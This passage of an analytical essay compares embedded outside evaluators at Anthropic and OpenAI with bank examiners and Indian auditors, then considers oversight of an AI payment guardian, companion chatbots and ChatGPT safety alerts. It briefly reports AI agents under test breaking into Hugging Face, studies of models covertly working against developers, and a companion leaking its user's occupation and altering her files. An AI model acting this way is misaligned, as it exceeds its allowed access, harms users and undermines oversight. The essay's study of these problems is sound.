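The European AI Act places duties on the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them, not on the software. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, organisations using such systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But a guardian that looks for payment fraud may well fall outside the high-risk class, and the Act doesn't count someone who uses AI for purely private purposes as a regulated user. The family therefore shouldn't assume the Act gives them anyone to hold responsible. Who bears a loss will depend largely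 on the contract and on national consumer and banking law, so the family should agree with the supplier on who would bear it before relying on the guardian.

The Gujarat reform is also an imperfect model for the old man because his savings are his own, whereas a factory's pollution harms its neighbours, which justifies taking away its choice of auditor. He should be able to dismiss a guardian he doesn't want. But a fraudster on the phone might tell him to turn it off. He could agree in advance to a one-day delay before it switches off, which would leave the decision with him while preventing a caller from rushing him into an immediate shutdown.

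The table compares the two systems in Gujarat with a monitor bundled with AI agents and with one possible arrangement for the old man.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the overseer | Who pays | Who reads the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | The factory and the regulator, which rarely used it |
| Gujarat, reformed system | Researchers, at random | A central fund, with a later bonus for accuracy | The same two readers; colleges back-check a fifth of the readings |
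| AI monitor bundled with the agents it watches | The agents' supplier | The customer, through the price of the agents | The supplier, and the customer if the contract says so |
| The old man's payment guardian | He does, and switching it off takes a day | He does, at a flat fee that doesn't depend on how many payments go through | He does, with anyone he has chosen; an outside checker samples the payments it passed |

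## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of Claude and ChatGPT, began letting outside evaluators work at their offices and examine their internal systems. The evaluators were meant to see much of what employees see and still publish what they found. Each company picked its own evaluators, as factories in Gujarat once picked their own auditors. The best known evaluator, a Californian nonprofit called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), takes no payment from either company but depends on both for access.

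### Testing models from outside

Before 2025, outside evaluators mostly gave questions and tasks to a finished or nearly finished model and studied its replies. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude in March 2023, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Neither company was required to show METR its next model.

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The agreements were voluntary, and Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, noted that a similar promise to the British institute a year earlier had brought mixed results. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept it by June 2024, but it was unclear whether OpenAI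 had shared any model before launch.

Tests of this kind show how a model behaves in the test. It is very hard to tell from them what the model will do elsewhere, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The tests also don't show how the company trained the model or whether its staff follow their own safety rules. Companies did much of the reporting themselves, too. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it reported outsiders' findings in its own publications "where possible and relevant".

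Access then grew quickly. For a review in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of a risk report and a draft of the company's internal review of it, and let METR interview key employees. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test their most capable internal models. The tests, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, included reading the models' raw chains of thought, the working text a model writes before it answers. METR says the companies decided which non-public evidence it could disclose but had no editorial control over the report.

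The terms still varied between evaluations. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. A month earlier, METR (2026) had found that a section of Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with too small a sample. METR could evidently publish criticism of a company it relied on for access, but this criticism concerned the quality of an argument, which is easier for a company to tolerate than the exposure of something it had hidden.

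In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models. METR and Redwood investigated. Reuters reported that they had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers pointed out gaps in the data. If they had left after two days, they would have had to write their report from an incomplete record.

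### The pledges of September 2026

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in SE Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same kind of access.

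Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them a few days later. At the end of the month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. It includes independent evaluation, but Reuters noted that it does not specify how to carry it out.

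"Employee-like" is a demanding standard. Employees don't have to specify in advance which documents will matter. They read discussions they aren't part of and hear at lunch that another team is worried about something. Much of the reason to put an evaluator in the building is to give them this kind of informal information, since a company could send selected files to an evaluator anywhere.

### METR at Anthropic

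Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, Reuters reported. Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

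METR's team is not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture (network design) of Anthropic's models. The first two exclusions protect customers' privacy and the company's ability to get legal advice, and would rarely keep METR from learning how dangerous a model is. The third is harder to judge because architecture is a valuable trade secret but could also affect safety, for instance if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

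Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly question them as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. The possibility of public criticism gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly. But readers still can't judge whether a disputed redaction was justified, because they can't see the removed material.

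Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third (METR) | Like an employee's | Much the same as the second tier |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. A company might reasonably want to see how carefully an evaluator handles secrets before trusting it with more. But if the company alone decides which evaluators move up, a first-tier evaluator has a reason to be agreeable in its review.

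According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company uses outside evaluators because it can't publish everything that bears on its safety decisions. Some of that material would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators can examine it and tell the public what they conclude. The public then has to trust the evaluators instead of the company, so the evaluators' independence matters more than it would if anyone could check the evidence.

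### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI had already tried close access on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine its internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers were accompanied on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the two nonprofits agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future.

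On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, each of which has a separate task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quote the terms at length.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to examine whether its models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether its safeguards would catch this. OpenAI has broken the question into four claims to assess: that training did not encourage this behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include any questions it couldn't assess.

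METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this assessment is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The two have only preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training, and they plan a longer follow-up in early 2027. Transluce can't publicly share its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model as it computes, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Goodfire's role looks like contract work to Mowshowitz.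 He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

### Publishing what employees say

OpenAI's strictest terms concern conversations with its staff. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance, and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. By her reading, only two may talk to employees at all.

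Apollo also can't publish information from those conversations unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a safety check for a weekend. Apollo could look for a log of the gap and publish what it records. If Apollo has no access to such a log, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it still can't publish what the engineer said.

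There is a decent argument for checking what employees say, since they can be mistaken or repeat gossip, and a careful reporter would also want a second source. But that source may be the company under assessment. The contact rule makes this worse, because an employee with something embarrassing to report may never start the conversation if she knows her employer will hear about it. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that AI companies allow private interviews with staff. OpenAI's terms for Apollo fall well short of that.

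Under its published terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

The differences between the two companies' arrangements are easier to see side by side.

| Kind of distance | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
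|---|---|---|
| Physical distance | Office space at the company | Apollo's team works inside OpenAI; Goodfire also embeds researchers |
| Access | Similar to the internal risk teams', without customer data, privileged material or architecture | Selected models, data and records for each task; staff contact limited; no Slack |
| Familiarity | Potentially high: ongoing access after years of earlier work, and staff encouraged to talk | Lower for short projects, such as six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo; METR has years of earlier work with OpenAI too |
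| Organisational independence | Anthropic chose METR but doesn't pay it and can't veto its findings; METR can dispute redactions in public | OpenAI chose all four; Apollo can explain the effect of redactions but needs proof or OpenAI's confirmation to publish what staff say |

In some ways OpenAI's arrangement is the more distant one. Short stays leave less time for friendships to form, and if one of the four organisations becomes too lenient, that doesn't compromise the other three. But each sees only its own part, and none has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which Mowshowitz considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator.

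### Arguments over control and money

The two companies resisted some of this independence during the negotiations. Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company staff observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. One of these people said that Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by 8 October.

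Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators already known to it controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The terms published in October and November fit these replies reasonably well, but those terms came after the period Reuters described, so they can't establish what the companies first asked for.

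Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator caused a separate argument about money. In September it named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture had run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, and Anthropic would pay for the evaluation directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports, which makes independence and transparency critical. Anthropic acknowledged that standards for funding were unsettled and said it was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

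Anthropic now says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It's hard to see how a firm with a joint business group would meet a strict version of that test. The problem may be everything else Accenture earns from the partnership, which could be much more than the evaluation fee. Paying a flat fee from a central fund, as in the Gujarat experiment, would not remove the incentive to protect that other income.

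An open letter from evaluators calls for a rule that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. It also calls for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the techniques behind modern AI. The evaluators who wrote it have an interest too, since a strict rule would exclude large consulting firms that compete with them for the work, but that is no reason to think the rule is wrong.

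### Three dismissals

Before OpenAI announced its programme, it dismissed three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. thezvi says the ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration, and takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

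All three have criticised the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Korbak wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get an employee's access rather than a contract for a specific job. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week he saw outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already made the commitment.

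OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns to help establish industry best practices. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. The published terms support the former employees' main complaint, though people may judge a company harshly when it has just dismissed them. Someone who can speak only to approved colleagues and can't use Slack doesn't have an ordinary employee's access.

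Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they may affect the evaluators' work. Staff who remember what happened to the contact person for an earlier investigation may say less to the next evaluators. This argument, made by Mowshowitz, is plausible, but nobody has measured whether OpenAI's staff have become more guarded.

### When access is the payment

Donors fund METR, so it seems to avoid the problem that Gujarat's auditors had. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But METR accepts access to models and free computing credits from AI companies, which it uses for research as well as evaluations. Without the companies' cooperation, it could still test released models, as it has with those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but it could not do the work described here.

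METR and Redwood said that while drafting, editing and redacting their Hugging Face report, they considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators in after serious incidents. They also revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone at OpenAI's suggestion. They said they stood by their findings and that, apart from what they had disclosed, they removed nothing important to their conclusions in response to OpenAI's feedback.

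This admission is more informative than most accusations of capture because it shows that a public-spirited motive can also compromise evaluators. They wanted outside investigations to keep happening, and that gave them a reason to write more gently, though nobody had bribed them and they weren't protecting friends. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, described the worry more generally, telling Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Paying them from a neutral fund would not help, because the company would still control the access they need.

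In a disclosure that SE Gyges quotes, METR also says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for financial auditors. That might be right, but few people understand these systems well enough to evaluate them, and many of those who do have worked or socialised together. A rule that excluded everyone with a friend at Anthropic could leave evaluators who were independent but didn't know what to look for.

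### Whether six people are enough

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. Employee-level access gives them as many documents to follow as an employee has, he says, and a small team will spend most of its time keeping up. He would still rather have the arrangement than not. John Strand, who owns another security firm, calls it exactly the type of oversight people have been asking for.

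Krell is surely right that six people can't read everything, but unpredictable spot checks could deter false reports, as back-checks seem to have done in Gujarat. METR would need a tip to find a single serious incident that staff have kept quiet about, so the freedom to talk to staff may help it more than a few extra evaluators would.

Apollo is also sending six people to OpenAI, but they will examine four claims rather than a whole company's risks and practices. They will probably reach firmer conclusions on those claims than METR's team could on any comparable claim, but they will be less likely to come across a problem that nobody anticipated.

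### What evaluators had published by November

METR published its most revealing findings from inside a company on 5 November. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the work began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. The assessment is therefore evidence about close access, but it doesn't test the October terms.

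METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that figure. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast.

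Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7. METR's was higher because it included models that the company hadn't released, but the difference is well within the margin of error. METR's access was more useful for explaining the acceleration than for measuring it. For example, it let METR rule out faster growth in the computing power used for training.

Anthropic made its heaviest cuts to that explanation. It had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the cuts removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and list the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to speed up, worsening the risks.

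His argument has some merit, since evidence about what speeds up AI progress is useful to anyone who wants to go faster. But it also means that, for this risk, the company has the best reason to withhold the evidence the public most needs, and narrower redaction rights would not remove that conflict.

METR also published a review of Anthropic's August risk report, after comparing the public version with a private one. METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An outsider with only the public version could not have made that comparison. The finding may not have been bad news for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public for the first time, because investors may like to hear that its research is accelerating. A finding that alarmed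 investors as well as safety researchers would be a better test of Anthropic's tolerance of unfavorable findings.

METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes no report attributed to the six-person team at Anthropic. OpenAI's four assessors signed their agreements only later that month, and Apollo's four months will run into 2027.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares outside evaluators to resident bank examiners, and their daily work is similar. Both work on site, read internal documents and can ask staff about what the documents leave out. Research on American banks gives some reason to expect this arrangement to help, but only by analogy, and most of the "local" supervisors in that research were a drive away from the banks.

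Bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. American law lets federal examiners inspect a bank's records and question its staff, and the bank can't put any part of its business off limits. If their agencies think a bank has broken a rule or is doing something dangerous, they can order it to stop, fine it and remove its managers. METR has whatever access Anthropic grants, and SE Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke all of METR's authority whenever it likes. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading, Anthropic seemed to have crossed its own safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

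Bank examiners and outside AI evaluators differ less in their funding than they seem to, because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) gets most of its income from fees it charges the banks it supervises. But a bank can't choose its examiner or withhold its fee because an examiner was too strict, although it can sometimes switch to another regulator.

METR does have the advantage that it can publish its findings, whereas bank examiners keep most of theirs confidential. But publicity is METR's only sanction, so redactions limit it more than they would limit an examiner, who can act on evidence that the public never sees. METR can only persuade people, and it persuades fewer of them if it can't show them the evidence.

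Legal powers would not guarantee tough oversight. The New York Fed's supervisors had them and, by their own account, still deferred to the banks. But the law did prevent a bank from removing them. A company could give its evaluators some of that security through a contract with a fixed term of perhaps two years and a requirement that the company publicly explain any decision to end it early. The company could still break the contract and pay damages, but it couldn't quietly let an evaluator's access lapse after a bad report.

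## Deciding what a personal guardian may see and whom it may tell

How much the old man lets his payment guardian see depends partly on whom it tells. Just as an AI company can withdraw access from an evaluator whose findings it dislikes, he could switch the guardian off after a day's delay or start paying in cash. Few people would blame him for doing so if it had told his daughter how much he spent on whisky.

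### How people respond to control

In 2006, the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld published an experiment on whether control makes people less generous. One player had 120 units of money and decided how many to give a second player, who received two units for each one given. Before that decision, the second player could force the first to give at least a small minimum. Someone who cared only about money would give nothing if left free and exactly the minimum if forced, so imposing the minimum looks sensible.

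People gave about 23 units on average when the other player left them free to choose, and about 17.5 when the other player required at least 10. The least generous people gave more under the minimum, but this gain was smaller than the drop in giving from the rest. Many of those who gave less said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

Later experiments found similar resentment but less damage. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the 10-unit version and again saw people hold back under control, though they called their result an unsuccessful replication. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, reported four repetitions with 476 people. The loss of goodwill was usually too small to cancel the benefit of the minimum. But among another 228 people, who received a flat fee whatever they chose, the loss clearly outweighed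 the benefit. Perhaps people show more resentment of control when doing so costs them nothing. If so, a family that asks the old man how he would feel about a guardian may hear stronger objections than he would act on.

The game tests a restriction rather than surveillance, so it is closer to a cap on the old man's payments than to a program that reads them. How the restriction is set also seems to matter. In related experiments, a minimum that both players had agreed on often did not reduce effort. This is a reason to let the old man help set the guardian's limits.

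Evidence about surveillance itself comes mostly from workplaces. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined results from 70 separate samples of people:

| Outcome | Correlation with electronic monitoring |
|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting the firm's resources | 0.09 |

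These are small effects. A correlation of 0.1 means that monitoring accounts for about 1% of the differences between people. The last row is also ambiguous, because firms may monitor more closely where staff already misbehave. Still, employers usually justify monitoring by its effect on performance, and Siegel and colleagues found no such effect on average.

The averages hide differences in how employers monitor workers. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues found that workers had better attitudes when their employers monitored them more openly and less invasively. Monitoring without an explicit purpose did not improve performance. An employee who dislikes monitoring usually has to put up with it or find another job, but the old man can get rid of his guardian. The guardian's designers therefore can't take much comfort from a small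 average effect, because they need to worry about the minority of people who would mind a great deal.

### What companion users left unread

The old man also has to watch his guardian. People who live with AI companions, which are chatbots they treat as friends or partners, have some experience of this. Some companions can now keep long-term memories, wake on a timer while the user is away, send email and post online. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) reports how ten women who had built or modified such companions described living with them. Nine of the women regarded theirs as romantic partners.

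Several people deliberately limited what they looked at. One connected her companion to email so that it could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. Forwarding the messages by hand would have been easier, but she thought of the letters as part of its own life. Another rarely interfered with her companion's diaries, but when it gave away her occupation in a public forum post, she told it to delete and revise what it had written.

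Feng and colleagues use these cases to argue for "protective visibility" rather than making everything a companion does visible. Two things should stay open to inspection and correction however close the relationship becomes. The first is any record about the user, including the system's guesses, later changes to those guesses, and what a request to forget actually removes. The second is any action with consequences outside the relationship, such as a purchase, a public post or a message to someone else. Under this rule, the companion's diary can stay private, but its letters to pen pals should be open to inspection because real people receive them.

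They also read, but did not run, the code of twelve open-source projects and found that users would struggle to see any of this from the conversation. Some programs keep a record in storage after the user asks them to forget it. Others store the model's impressions of the user, which the user has never confirmed. A limit might also be much weaker than it sounds. Some projects use code to block messages under set conditions, while others only give the model a written instruction to hold back. One woman put a firm limit on her companion only after it had altered files on her computer.

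For the old man, protective visibility would mean that he can read and correct a note that he is often confused in the evenings, and can see every message the guardian has sent about him. If he tells the guardian never to contact his son, the program should remove the son's number from the list of people the guardian can contact, because an instruction to the model would work only as long as the model followed it.

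The interviews are weak evidence for a general rule. All ten women came from one social media platform, and nobody checked what they said about how they had set up their companions. The proposal also depends on people noticing what is wrong with a message when they can inspect it. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) tested this with 300 people. Each wrote a reply or a post, such as an update for colleagues, and then compared it with an AI agent's version, which disclosed something private, such as the user's money troubles. Nearly half (48%) preferred the agent's version or thought both were good.

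Zhang and colleagues then asked participants which disclosures they considered harmful. The rate of harmful disclosure was 15.7% in people's own drafts. It would have risen to 38.4% if those who strictly preferred the agent's version had used it, and to 55.0% if those who liked both had used it too. The researchers had picked agent messages that leaked, written by models from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't measure how often agents leak. They do suggest that a guardian should point out what a message reveals and to whom, rather than just show the old man a draft and ask if it looks all right.

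### Alerts from chatbots and phones

Companies have already made some of these choices for ordinary users. The table describes two ChatGPT features and one that Google introduced on Pixel phones in the United States.

| Feature | What it examines | Where the processing happens | Who hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT parental controls | A linked teenager's conversations, for serious signs of self-harm, disordered eating or violence | OpenAI's systems, with staff reviewing self-harm and eating concerns before an alert goes out | The linked parent, who learns the type of concern but gets no transcript |
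| ChatGPT Trusted Contact | An adult's conversations, for serious signs of self-harm | OpenAI's systems, with staff reviewing every alert | The user first, then one adult the user has named, who gets no transcript |
| Google's Scam Detection for calls | The sound of a phone call, for patterns typical of fraud | The phone itself | The user, during the call |

A parent and a teenager must both agree to link their accounts, and either can end the link. According to OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the parent is notified if the teenager ends it. Trusted Contact, the feature for adults, gives the user more control. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the contact must accept the role, and either person can withdraw at any time. Before any alert goes out, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the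 user to start the conversation themselves.

Neither the parent nor the named contact can read the chats, but OpenAI's reviewers have to learn enough about the chats to judge whether the concern is serious. Whether someone accepts that may depend on whether they worry more about family or strangers finding out.

Google's feature avoids outside reviewers. At launch, Google said the phone analysed the call without storing the audio or sending it anywhere. The feature was off by default and beeped during calls so that the other person knew it was running. A fraudster who hears the beep may hang up or persuade the victim to switch to another phone. An app like OnGuardAI's alerts the family so that someone can interrupt, but the family then learns about the call.

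Processing images on the device doesn't answer every objection to being watched. The woman with the pen-pal companion told Feng and colleagues that she would probably not want it to have a camera, even if the images never left her own equipment, because she wanted to look her best in front of her partner.

### Testing whether the alerts arrive

In 2026, Common Sense Media, an American group that rates technology for families, tested ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers on 18 August. Its researchers posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parent accounts, and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) reports that only a handful of alerts reached the parents' accounts. According to TechRadar's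 *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'*, none of these alerts came from the new accounts. The researchers eventually got alerts from older accounts with weeks of worrying conversations.

OpenAI replied that most of the testing might have finished before the parental controls were fully active. KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reports that the researchers linked each pair of accounts before starting the conversations, but OpenAI says the link takes several hours to become active, and its help page mentions a delay of up to a few hours. If that explains the missing alerts, the test can't show how many crises the system would catch on an established account. But it would also mean that a worried parent who links the accounts gets no alerts for the first few hours, which may be when they most need them.

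Common Sense Media has interests on both sides. Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think* notes that the institute that ran the test receives money from the OpenAI Foundation and from companies whose products it evaluates. The group also sponsored a California law that covers parental alerts, crisis referrals and age checks from July 2027. The best way to settle the dispute would be to repeat the test on accounts linked for at least a day and publish how many staged crises produced an alert and how long each alert took.

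Delay may be a problem even when the alerts work. In LiFO's *ChatGPT*, a Greek article from October 2025, a father who tested the original controls says his alert about a dangerous conversation arrived 24 hours later. OpenAI said in May 2026 that it tries to review Trusted Contact alerts in under an hour. The alerts are also easy to avoid because they cover an account, which a teenager who resents them can stop using. The same father got round the controls in five minutes by logging out and creating a new account, and Consumer Reports adds that a teenager can use ChatGPT without logging in at all.

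Many families won't make these decisions. Drawing mainly on experience with social media, Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues that parental controls fail to help most families because people don't understand them or never turn them on.

### From telling nobody to telling the authorities

A guardian can sometimes protect a person without reporting anything. In the Common Sense Media tests, ChatGPT reliably refused sexual role play, which protected the teenager without informing on them. Telling nobody also lets people stay as frank as they seem to be with a computer when they think no one else is listening. Blocking a payment without telling anyone works less well, because the old man will want to know why the shop never got his money.

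Alerting only the person the guardian serves leaves the decision to him, which is enough if he has paid a bill twice by accident. It is least useful once a fraudster has won his trust, because he will insist that the payment is fine and an overly warm guardian may agree with him.

If a user names his daughter as a contact, she can do things the guardian can't, such as ring him and hear that he sounds frightened. She doesn't need his bank statements for this. Following the model of Trusted Contact, the guardian could tell her that a large payment to a stranger looks worrying and suggest that she call. It could also tell him before it alerts her, so he can ring her himself.

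If staff at the company that runs the guardian review its alerts, they may hear about the payment before his daughter does. Their review can prevent false alarms, but it takes time and lets more people see his affairs, so he should know about it before he signs up. The company might also want to use records of his payments to improve its product or sell him insurance, so the contract should let staff use them only to check alerts and fix faults.

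Reporting to an authority is the hardest step to reverse. When OpenAI launched its parental controls, it was still working out when to contact the police or emergency services, for example if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) also accepts that some alerts will be false alarms, but considers them better than staying silent. That is reasonable for an alert to a parent about suicide, but much less so for a report to the police about an odd payment.

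Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a guardian flags 90% of the frauds and 1% of the honest payments. Out of 100,000 payments by its customers, it would flag 90 frauds and 999 honest payments, so only about 8% of the flagged payments would be fraudulent. Reporting every flagged payment to the police would waste a lot of time and embarrass hundreds of people.

Now suppose the guardian asks the customer about each flagged payment before telling anyone else. If the customer's answers clear 90% of the honest payments but also a third of the frauds, 60 frauds and about 100 honest payments remain flagged. More than a third of the remaining flags are real, which makes them worth a relative's attention. But the guardian has also cleared 30 frauds, because those victims believed the fraudster and vouched for the payment. That is a reason to keep the one-day hold on large first payments,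 whatever the customer says.

### Therapists and care-home ombudsmen

Human professionals have faced the same choice for decades. In 1969, a student in California told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. In the case that followed, *Tarasoff v. Regents*, California's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect someone their patient seriously threatens. Many American states now have some version of this duty, though some allow therapists to give a warning without requiring it.

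A duty to report can make people less willing to confide the information that reports depend on. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that requiring therapists to report dangerous patients raised a state's homicides by about 5%, perhaps because those patients stopped talking or therapists avoided treating them. Comparisons between states can't rule out every other cause, but the estimate is a reason not to assume that more reporting means more safety.

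The therapist's duty protects someone other than the patient, so it gives little support for reporting the old man when only his own savings are at risk. The duty would be more relevant if a fraudster were using his account to pass on money stolen from other people. The guardian could then stop the transfer and refer the case to the provider's fraud staff, who would decide whether to involve the bank or the police.

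A closer comparison is the long-term care ombudsman, who takes up complaints on behalf of care home residents in every American state. Under federal rules, the ombudsman follows the resident's wishes and generally can't identify the resident without their consent, even to report suspected abuse. This lets residents who are afraid of the staff speak safely, but it also means an ombudsman sometimes knows about abuse and has to leave it unreported.

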